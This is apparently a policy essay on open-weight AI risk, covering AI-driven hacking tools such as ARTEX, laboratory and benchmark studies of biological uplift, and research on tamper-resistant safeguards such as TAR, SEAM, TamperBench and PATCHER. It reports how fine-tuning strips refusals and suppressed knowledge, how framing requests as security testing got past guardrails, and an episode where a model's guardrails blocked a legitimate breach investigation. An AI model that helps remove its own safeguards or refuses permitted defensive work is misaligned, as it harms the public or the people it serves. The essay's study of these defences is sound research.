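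Some systems will never get a patch. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* explains that the NCSC's annual report describes energy companies with old equipment that was never meant to be connected to the internet. Older industrial machinery may be hard to patch or unable to run modern protections. The NCSC advises replacing internet-facing systems that can't be patched or monitored, or taking them offline, and assuming until then that someone may already have broken in. This is sensible but expensive, and a power company can't do it in the few months that the lag allows.

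Defenders may eventually automate much of their side too. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible "self-healing network", in which an organisation's own AI agents would find and patch flaws in the software it runs without waiting for the supplier. Open weights would suit this well, because the organisation could run the agents privately and cheaply. But an organisation that alters a supplier's software takes on the risk of breaking it, and the method doesn't help machines that can't accept new software.

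The balance therefore differs between systems. A company that actively maintains its software and can ship a fix overnight may gain from wide access, at least once it has dealt with the many vulnerabilities found at first. A hospital or water company with old equipment is more likely to lose. Better models increase the danger to both kinds of organization, but they don't speed up patching at those with old equipment.

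### Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face gives supporters of open weights a good example of a defender who needed them. In July 2026, its staff turned to open-weight models after Claude's guardrails blocked their investigation of the break-in. One of those models was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His reason is that a ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

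Delangue is right that closed models' safeguards can hinder defenders. Investigating an attack looks much like preparing one, so a filter that checks only the text of a request will sometimes misclassify it. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register for access to their most capable cyber models, which should help. But a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for an application to go through, and a smaller company may not have heard of the scheme.

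Still, Hugging Face is not a typical victim, because it employs people who know how to run a large model and already had one available. That model was several months behind the frontier but good enough for the job. The episode is therefore a strong argument against taking away the open-weight models defenders already have. It is a weaker argument for publishing the next frontier model, unless attackers improve so much that defenders can no longer manage with the old one.

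### What criminals use

Much of the earlier public record of AI-assisted crime involved closed models, partly because their providers can see misuse and report it. Developers of open-weight models can't see how downloaded copies are used, so a count of published cases would make these models look safer than they are.

The record changed in November 2026, when the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Its developer says he meant it for authorised security testing, but criminals and state-backed hackers had been using it since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). In South Korea, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.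 Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, gave attackers a route into more than 2,250 downstream organisations.

ARTEX users supply their own model, which can be Claude or GPT. On the attackers' installations the FBI had analysed, however, Chinese models were the most common, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI attributed this to a balance of capabilities, low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails" when the user presents the work as security testing.

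These are open-weight models, but the FBI's account doesn't show that attackers ran them on their own hardware. ARTEX connects to outside providers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also reports that Amazon caught one group stealing other people's access keys to AI services and using them to pay for the search for more keys. In cases like that, a hosting company could in principle have noticed the attackers and cut them off. The problem was that the models were cheap and had few guardrails, and it would have existed even if nobody could download them. If hosts became stricter, however, the attackers could switch to running their own copies, which users of a closed model could not do.

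Attackers also preferred a cheap family of models to the most capable ones. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to many incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools, and it says the attacks use the same techniques and vulnerabilities as before, only faster and against more targets. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) calls this "Same Old Holes". For ordinary crime, then, the lag behind the frontier matters less than price, and good models are already available to everyone. The lag matters more for well-defended targets such as the one in Zero Energy, which weaker models failed to break into.

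Public evidence is still limited. The Jakarta Post reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks. It doesn't name the models involved, so it's impossible to say how much of the harm depended on open weights.

ARTEX's developer took the program down in October after reports of abuse. By then other people had copied and modified it, and someone was selling a commercial version. In early November researchers could still find more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet.

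## Biological weapons: how much a model helps and what remains difficult

The evidence on biology is weaker than the evidence on hacking. AISI can let a model attack a simulated company network from start to finish, but nobody can safely stage a biological attack to see whether a model helps. Researchers instead test parts of the problem, such as what a model knows, whether it can operate specialised software, and whether its users do better at harmless laboratory work. Steph Guerra calls these tests "snapshots" in an interview with RAND. Any judgement about whether open-weight models will soon be able to cause mass harm through biology depends on how much these tests reveal about a complete attack.

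### The stages of an attack

An attacker would have to learn what to do, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of a usable weapon and release it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, and Guerra describes getting information from a model as "one small step on what would be a long pathway".

| Stage | What a language model could offer | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explanations, plans, answers to follow-up questions | The user's judgement about whether an answer is right |
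| Materials | Advice about equipment and supplies | The supplies themselves, or the money for them |
| Laboratory work | Instructions, and help when an experiment fails | Practised hands and a working laboratory |
| Production | Technical advice | Facilities and time |
| Release | Help with planning | Someone willing to do it |

Most of the public evidence concerns knowledge and laboratory work.

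In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra distinguishes three ways AI could add to the danger. It could make biological weapons easier to acquire, help someone get past the controls on materials, or help design a weapon that doesn't exist in nature. Easier acquisition probably matters most for amateurs, while new designs matter more for skilled groups and states, which need less help with the basics.

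### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do virology tasks. In the summer of 2025, 153 participants spent eight weeks attempting the tasks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

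Together, the five tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but they involved a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced the virus and measured RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

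The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that models lower the success rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

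Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks statistically. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice with only the internet has a 20% chance of completing a task, the estimate implies about 28% with a model, and the interval runs from 15% to 52%. They put the probability that models help at all at 85.5%. This pooled analysis is weaker evidence than the main outcome because the researchers chose it after the trial.

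The trial's paper calls the benefit modest, which is fair for a single task, but small gains can multiply over a long project. Someone with a 50% chance at each of five independent stages has about a 3% chance of completing them all. If a model raises each chance to 70%, a ratio of 1.4, the overall chance rises to about 17%. The trial did not show this effect. Its pooled estimate for the three central tasks together was 1.32, slightly below the figure for a typical task. But only nine people completed all three, so the trial had little chance of detecting such an effect.

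The trial was also too small, given the success rates it observed. Its design assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the central tasks. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the model made no difference.

The models' benefit was clearer in partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the model group's confidence in the models declined over the eight weeks. Participants who used the models most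 were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them less.

### Why the result may not hold for newer models

The trial's details only partly support the most reassuring interpretation, that laboratory work requires manual skill a chatbot can't teach. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, and there the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. A better model may not make these factual errors, and Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology systems released since the trial already make far fewer.

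A more practised user, or one with an agent that operates laboratory software, might also get more help from the same model. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

In other respects the trial was easier than working alone. It gave novices a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require them to combine the tasks into one project. An amateur working alone wouldn't have these advantages, so 5% or 6% overstates how many could do comparable work. Their absence would lower the success rate with or without a model, but that doesn't show how much a model would change the rate.

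Trained biologists may be more worrying than novices. They can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest as one reason other studies have found AI useful to researchers. Someone with a biology degree and bad intentions might therefore gain more from AI than these participants did, and would already know more at the start.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before they began.

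### Written tests and company thresholds

Language models do much better on tests. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* cites a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists. Hong's participants could use o3, and nearly all of them still failed to complete the central tasks, so a model can evidently do well on such a test without giving its user an expert's abilities.

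More recent models have moved further ahead. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filter off, and they scored higher than every human expert on its written tests. Their results were strong but less conclusive on tasks they had to carry out as agents. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish one model from another. The recent gains are concentrated in hard questions that researchers think matter for real-world danger, though that link is a theory.

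Such tests measure the model on its own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that high scores leave it unclear whether a novice benefits, and compares people with and without models on computer-based tasks. Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4, in which participants wrote plans, and The Counterfactual gives the uplift as 2.53 times. That is near the top of Hong's interval, but a better plan doesn't show that the participant could complete the experiment.

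Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use examples to argue that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Hong's trial doesn't refute this, because its participants were mostly undergraduates paid by the hour, and Brent and McKelvey are concerned with people who badly want to succeed. But examples of good guidance don't show that anyone could follow it all the way to a weapon.

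Developers have to decide what to do before researchers resolve this. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), but not its threshold for help with novel ones (CB-2). The CB-1 judgment does not measure how many amateurs would succeed.

Guerra's assessment in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) is compatible with this. She says that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which could mean the most dangerous thresholds or most of the dangerous ones.

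It is less certain whether AI can help design new pathogens. In 2023 Amodei predicted that AI could give step-by-step instructions for designing lethal pathogens within two to three years, but in March 2025 the US National Academies judged that current limitations ruled out AI-designed pandemic pathogens in the near term (War on the Rocks, 2026). Since then, scientists have used AI to design new viruses, though these infect only bacteria. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Axios, the company doesn't make that ability generally available in its most capable model. The publisher of an open-weight model can't restrict access in this way.

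### Open-weight models in biology

RAND's 2026 study of open-weight models found that their safeguards were easy to remove and that their abilities were "quite comparable to those of frontier models". Guerra doesn't name the models or the tests in her account, so it is hard to judge how close the abilities are. She also notes that a model's abilities are only one part of an attack.

The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and refused none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. If so, people can now download a model that is probably better at biology than the closed models that the novices in Hong's trial used in 2025, and the trial's modest result is out of date even for free models.

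GLM-5.2's low refusal rate is not unusual. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models from ten developers. On questions that a model should decline, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model's rate was close to the highest. Even a careless user has little need to tamper with a model that rarely refuses.

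Few developers investigate how dangerous their open-weight models could become. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four approaches to testing suited to the particular risks of open weights, and reviews 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. OpenAI is a rare exception. To test the worst case for gpt-oss, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. It ran that test in August 2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

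For biology, the second premise is half established. Open-weight models are close behind closed ones on tests of knowledge, but no public experiment shows that this knowledge would enable an amateur to complete the remaining stages. The best available experiment used models that are now old.

### Barriers that weaken and barriers that remain

Knowledge is the barrier that models weaken most directly, because they can explain a paper at whatever level the reader needs and answer questions about it. They are also weakening a second barrier, the skill needed to use specialised software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on biological design tools, programs that normally require expertise. The agents could select such tools and begin to operate them. The study didn't establish that they could design anything dangerous,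 and it recommends testing that next.

Testing a chatbot and a design tool separately could miss this danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. That matters for open weights because many biological tools and datasets are already public. Guerra wants tiered access to the most dangerous data, so that only legitimate scientists can use it. Axios notes that restrictions could slow scientific progress.

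The need for hands-on skill will probably weaken more slowly as a barrier. A model that can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment may replace some of a mentor's advice, but the user still needs practice. Automation could eventually reduce that need by letting a machine do the work, but Hong's trial didn't test this.

Getting materials, facilities and money depends much less on how good the model is. Better advice can help someone look for materials, but a supplier can still refuse to sell them. It is harder to assess whether a model could make someone more willing to cause harm. RAND lists motivation among the barriers that AI may lower, and Guerra raises the question but says it is difficult to test.

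So as models improve, the controls on physical things have to do more of the work. The most important of these concerns DNA.

### How DNA screening works and where it ends

Laboratories often order custom DNA from manufacturers. Before filling an order, companies that screen check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms. If it matches, staff can ask what it is for and refuse to supply it. Screening works whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, a closed model or a downloaded one, so it is one of the few safeguards that still work after a model is openly released.

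Screening relies on a list of known sequences, so it can recognise those sequences and their close relatives but may miss a new design that resembles nothing on the list. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening. War on the Rocks goes further, saying that screening systems are failing against current AI. By contrast, CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes the design of novel organisms as considerably beyond the best AI systems of its time. But it agrees that fixed lists won't be enough, and it doubts that efforts to extend them will keep up.

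These claims conflict less than they seem to, because altering a known sequence enough to avoid a match on a screening list is much easier than designing a working organism, and the altered sequence may not function. Screening should therefore remain most useful against an amateur who copies something known, and least useful against an expert with good design tools. CB-1 and CB-2 make roughly the same distinction.

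Wide coverage matters as much as accurate screening, because a customer could take a refused order to a company that doesn't screen, possibly in another country. RAND (2026) found that several of the defences it recommends lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

### Whether biology favours the attacker

Amodei's argument that biology favours attackers is mainly about what happens after a pathogen is released, and Covid-19 supports it. Vaccine development was exceptionally fast, but the first people outside trials still had to wait until December 2020, about a year after the outbreak began, for a fully tested vaccine, and much of the world waited far longer. Guerra puts the confirmed death toll at about 7 million, and RAND's strategy is meant for events at least ten times as large.

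*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work by a RAND team, reaches the same conclusion on broader grounds. The only factor it finds in defenders' favour is better access to money, infrastructure and open science than attackers, who have to work in secret. Cheaper biotechnology and AI could reduce even that advantage.

Before a pathogen is released, though, the attacker has the harder job, because each attempt has to succeed at every stage and a defender can end it by blocking one. But defenders have to stop every attempt, since a single success could be a global catastrophe. Whether biology favours attackers therefore depends on how many people try and how often the early barriers stop them. A capable open-weight model could increase the number of plausible attempts even if each one remained very likely to fail.

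RAND's strategy tries to strengthen the barriers before a release as well as the response after it. Guerra groups its measures into four parts:

- managing access to dangerous information and AI tools;
- keeping attackers from obtaining materials, through screening of products and customers;
- detecting misuse early, by monitoring the use of AI models and sharing warning signs;
- responding quickly to an outbreak and identifying who caused it, which may also deter an attack.

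The strategy contains nine measures. Three restrict access to information and tools, one expands screening, two detect misuse, and three concern early warning, attribution and outbreak response.

Open weights weaken access controls and monitoring more than they weaken other defenses. RAND includes safeguards for open models among its access measures, though Guerra is uncertain whether such safeguards can resist tampering. Screening orders and responding to outbreaks don't depend on which model an attacker used. A country that expects capable open-weight models should therefore rely less on monitoring chatbots and more on screening orders and watching for outbreaks.

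Sharing warning signs could recover some of what monitoring loses. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains RAND's reasoning that an attacker might approach several AI models, DNA companies and equipment suppliers and look harmless to each, but someone who could see all the contacts might recognise a pattern. An attacker who uses only a downloaded model leaves no AI contacts to spot but still has to buy supplies. A shared system would need companies and governments to take part, and RAND says no single organisation can build one.

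Attribution prevents an attack only if the attacker fears being identified. RAND expects this to matter most for states and well-funded groups, which can get around controls on materials but have something to lose. For a lone person with few resources, RAND relies instead on cutting off information and supplies. Screening and deterrence may both fail against a skilled, well-funded group that doesn't care about retaliation, which leaves early detection and a fast response.

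The other problem is time, since RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to build, test and put into practice. The few months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones give software companies time to patch some flaws. In biology, those months might be enough to update a screening list, but not to build a vaccine factory or negotiate screening rules with other countries. Governments would have to start that work before knowing which model, if any, would make it necessary.

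## Safeguards that train a model not to help

The third premise of the argument against frontier releases is that no safeguard built into the weights yet withstands a determined user. Most of these safeguards train a model not to help with dangerous things it has already learned. They have a poor record so far, and researchers have begun to work out how much of this failure is unavoidable.

### Suppressed and absent knowledge

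Suppose a model scores 25% on four-option virology questions, the same as guessing would give. The knowledge may be absent because the model never learned any virology, or suppressed because its developer trained it not to show what it had learned. The score is the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who tampers with the model. They don't need to know any virology if the knowledge is only suppressed, since it is still in the model, but they have to supply it themselves if it is absent.

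Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an exact definition. Let Z be the internal signals that a model computes from a question, and Y the correct answer. The information is gone from those signals only if

I(Y; Z) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This means that no way of reading the signals, however clever, beats guessing from how common each answer is. If the model answers badly but some other way of reading Z does better, the information is only hidden.

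Their simplest example is a model with a single weight, which starts at zero. It trains on one harmful fact, coded as +1 or −1, and then on many harmless examples whose correct answer is 0. If each training step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards that step's answer, 50 harmless examples leave it at about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The output is so close to zero that an ordinary test would find nothing, yet the sign of the weight still reveals the fact.

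A real model has billions of weights, and nobody can try every possible way of reading them. A developer can therefore prove that a model still has some knowledge by recovering it, but can't prove that the knowledge is gone by failing to recover it.

### Refusal training and unlearning

In refusal training, a developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, often based on people's ratings of its answers. This training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to help a poisoner can still answer a medical student's questions about the same toxin.

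Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from the model. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of text on other subjects. Some methods train the model to predict the forget set badly, while others scramble the internal signals that the forget set produces in the model.

Despite the name, unlearning can leave knowledge in the model, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) found in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested several unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for the hazardous details themselves. One widely used method, RMU, cut the model's biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but the score averaged 64.9% after tampering, so most of the knowledge had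 probably remained in the model.

Researchers have repeatedly removed both kinds of suppression at low cost.

### Tampering Attack Resistance

Tamirisa's team wanted a safeguard that would survive this. Their 2024 method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), trains a model against simulated attacks:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. The developer fine-tunes a copy of it, as an attacker would.
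3. The developer measures how harmful the altered copy has become.
4. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less harm, while a second term in the calculation preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

In the weapons experiments, each simulated attack lasted 64 training steps, and the developers adjusted the original weights 750 times. In simplified symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimise

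a · E[H(A(θ))] + b · R(θ)

A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack A, and H measures how harmful the altered model is. E is the average over the attacks in the training set. R(θ) rises if the unattacked model gets worse at ordinary text or if its internal signals on such text drift from their starting point. a and b set the balance between limiting harm after an attack and preserving the model's ordinary abilities. If b were zero, the developer could satisfy the formula by filling the weights with noise, which would make the model safe but useless.

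The fourth step is difficult to calculate exactly, because a change to the original weights affects the altered copy only through a whole run of fine-tuning. As an approximation, TAR calculates which change to the altered copy would make it less harmful and applies that change to the original.

The choice of H also mattered. An earlier approach maximized the attacker's training error. The error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell, so an attacker only had to keep training. For weapons knowledge, Tamirisa's team instead trained the altered model to spread its predictions over many possible next words. The predictions eventually stayed spread out throughout the simulated attack.

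They then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, including some they had added because those attacks broke earlier versions. The table gives average scores on the weapons questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after tampering | TAR, before and after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, then 64.9% | 28.1%, then 35.2% |
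| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, then 46.0% | 28.4%, then 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, then 42.2% | 23.6%, then 28.6% |

The biosecurity result is the most impressive, because the unprotected model scored much lower on the other two subjects, which left less to suppress. But TAR also lowered the average score on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points, from about 68% to 57%. That is a large loss for a developer whose users can download a competitor's model instead.

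TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, requests designed to get past the safeguards succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa's team also acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from its simulated attacks, but expected later work to fix this easily.

### Self-destructing models

TAR developed from an older idea. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed models that would need so much data and computing to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. In a small experiment with a harmless task, they largely prevented a small language model from learning to identify people's gender, while it could still learn to classify their professions.

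Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, take the name more literally. With their method, SEAM, harmful fine-tuning is supposed to ruin the model's general abilities. Training works by repeatedly moving the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors. SEAM compares the direction that would improve harmful answers with the one that would improve ordinary answers, and trains the model until the two point in opposite directions as far as possible. Each step towards harmful answers is then also a step away from being useful. In symbols, SEAM minimises

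U(θ) + α · P(θ) + β · sim(g_harmful, g_ordinary)

where U is an unlearning term, P rewards refusals, and sim measures how closely the two directions g agree. The unlearning term makes an attack take longer, which gives the damage time to build up.

A failed attack on a TAR model should leave the attacker with a working model that still lacks the blocked ability, while a strong attack on a SEAM model should leave one that barely works. Wang and colleagues report that mild attacks on their models, which had 3 to 8 billion weights, achieved little and that strong attacks made the models unusable.

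The deterrent is limited because the attacker ruins only a copy of the model and can try again with the original file. The trap also depends on how well the developer anticipated the attacker's data. Wang's team built theirs from 4,000 examples of general harmful requests, which are very different from specialised virology data. A trap that did cover virology might also ruin an honest vaccine researcher's copy if their fine-tuning data looked similar.

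### TamperBench

Until recently, these methods were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and measure of success. In the review of open problems discussed earlier, Casper's team found that developers of safeguards often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers tested the safeguards, the best lasted several hundred steps.

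*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a common test that applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Two kinds were innocent fine-tuning that might accidentally weaken refusals, six were deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and one disturbed the model's internal activity while it ran. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added safeguards, including TAR.

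The harm score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model complies with harmful requests and gives specific, convincing answers. The team measured lost usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They tried 40 settings for each model and each kind of tampering, then kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

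Without that limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. A model that has lost that much ability may agree to any request, but it probably can't help much, so counting it as a success would be misleading.

All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added safeguard, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Ordinary safety training made no consistent difference. In the Qwen3 family, the fully trained models were somewhat harder to corrupt than the unfinished base models, but in the Llama 3 family they were somewhat easier.

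TAR did best of the five added safeguards, reducing the worst case by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. The TAR model may therefore have resisted tampering partly because it had become worse at answering questions of any kind.

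Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published safeguards to three models. None reliably withstood the full attacks. Two of the safeguards ruined the Llama models for legitimate users, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but still left average harm scores of at least 0.70.

The safeguards did better against a deliberately weak attack. After some adjustment, a safeguard called Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service and wants it to keep refusing harmful requests, but it wouldn't help much against a terrorist.

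TamperBench's main tests cover only models with up to 8 billion weights, although a few preliminary runs on models with 32 and 70 billion produced harm scores of 0.86 to 0.93. The benchmark uses general harmful requests to test whether a model still refuses, so a high score shows that the refusals are gone, but not that the model could help someone make a pathogen. The results also don't cover models that never learned the dangerous material.

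### Longer simulated attacks

One possible reason for TAR's failures is that its simulated attacks were too short. TAR must simulate new attacks each time it adjusts the original weights, so long attacks quickly require too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June by a team mainly from Tsinghua University, describes a way to simulate long attacks with less compute.

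Their method, PATCHER, runs one long simulated attack and records the total change it makes to the weights, δ. It then reuses that change for up to 1,000 adjustments before simulating another attack. During those adjustments it minimises

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the model's error in giving safe answers to harmful requests. The first term covers the model after the attack and the second covers it before. The team set α to 0.5, which gives them equal weight. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, or 1.55 times when the team ran the attacks and adjustments in parallel.

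The team tested three models and counted how often each gave a fully harmful answer after hostile fine-tuning. These are averages over their three sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 51% | 21% | 59% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 77% | 46% | 40% |

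This is real progress, but a model that gives a fully harmful answer to nearly half of harmful requests is not well protected. The benefit was also smaller on the larger models, although three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

The measured benefit also depends on which AI model judges the answers. The main results use a single judge. When the team tried four others on the smallest model, PATCHER still came first every time, but its average advantage over ordinary refusal training shrank to about a quarter of its original size. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, for example, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 15.5% to 11.5%.

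PATCHER was weaker still when the attack used unfamiliar data. With one new set of harmful examples, it lowered the rate on one test only from 76% to 71%. Some changes to the attacker's training settings also made PATCHER less effective. The team tested general refusals in models no larger than 8 billion weights, so the results don't show whether PATCHER would protect biological or cyber knowledge in a frontier model.

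### A limit in principle or weak methods

We can't tell from the experiments alone whether suppression is bound to fail. The field looks young, with room to improve. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on small models, and PATCHER's results improved quickly as its simulated attacks grew from 50 to 300 steps, though the gains tailed off after that. But both TAR and PATCHER did worse against attacks unlike those used in training. A developer has to choose the simulated attacks before release, while an attacker can study the model for years afterward and needs only one method that works.

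There is also a mathematical result. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, asked how a developer could make hostile fine-tuning slower. In a simplified setting, the best standard training methods are guaranteed to reach their goal in about

k = √(2Ld² / ε)

steps, where d is the distance the weights have to travel, ε is how much error the attacker will tolerate, and L describes how sharply the training landscape curves. Sharper curves force the attacker to take smaller steps.

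A developer can't do much about d, because a capable general model already starts close to most goals. They could try to trap the attacker in a dead end, but these are rare in large networks and hard to find. The remaining option is to raise L. Multiplying it by 100 would multiply the number of steps by 10. Rosati's team built a safeguard that raises L without changing the model's answers, and it slowed ordinary fine-tuning.

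They then proved that an attacker who knows enough can restore the original training speed by enlarging the model. The added size grows only in proportion to the original model, so the increase is modest. The proof covers a broad class of safeguards that work by slowing training, including the team's own. Better engineering won't remove this limit, because it is inherent to that class.

The proof doesn't cover every possible safeguard. SEAM relies on the direction of training as well as its speed, so the result may not apply to it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for methods that do something other than control speed. Mowshowitz's claim that nothing can fix open weights therefore goes further than the evidence supports. But given that evidence, a developer who relies on suppression today should expect a determined user to undo it.

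Developers can instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the released model, either by filtering the training data or by confining the knowledge to removable modules, parts of the network that they delete before release. Even this doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to learn the knowledge later. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose internal signals contain no information about the answers, yet it learns them in a single training step. Two models can give identical answers and still learn at very different speeds, so measuring what a model knows at release doesn't show how fast someone could teach it the rest. The example is artificial, and it doesn't show that a real model could learn virology so easily. The attacker also has to provide the correct answers, which someone attacking a model with suppressed knowledge may not need to have.

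## Safeguards that keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If data filtering or removable modules work as intended, an attacker has to teach the released model the missing subject, which should take more data and training than restoring suppressed knowledge.

### Deep Ignorance

To find out how well filtering works, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. The researchers came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models. They had hundreds of millions of documents to check, so they designed a filter with two stages:

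1. A program searches each document for keywords, which another AI model had collected from 24,453 documents on related biology. A document with fewer than two keywords stays in the training data. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those that are really about the unwanted subject. A leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs may mention pathogens, for example, but the classifier should keep it.

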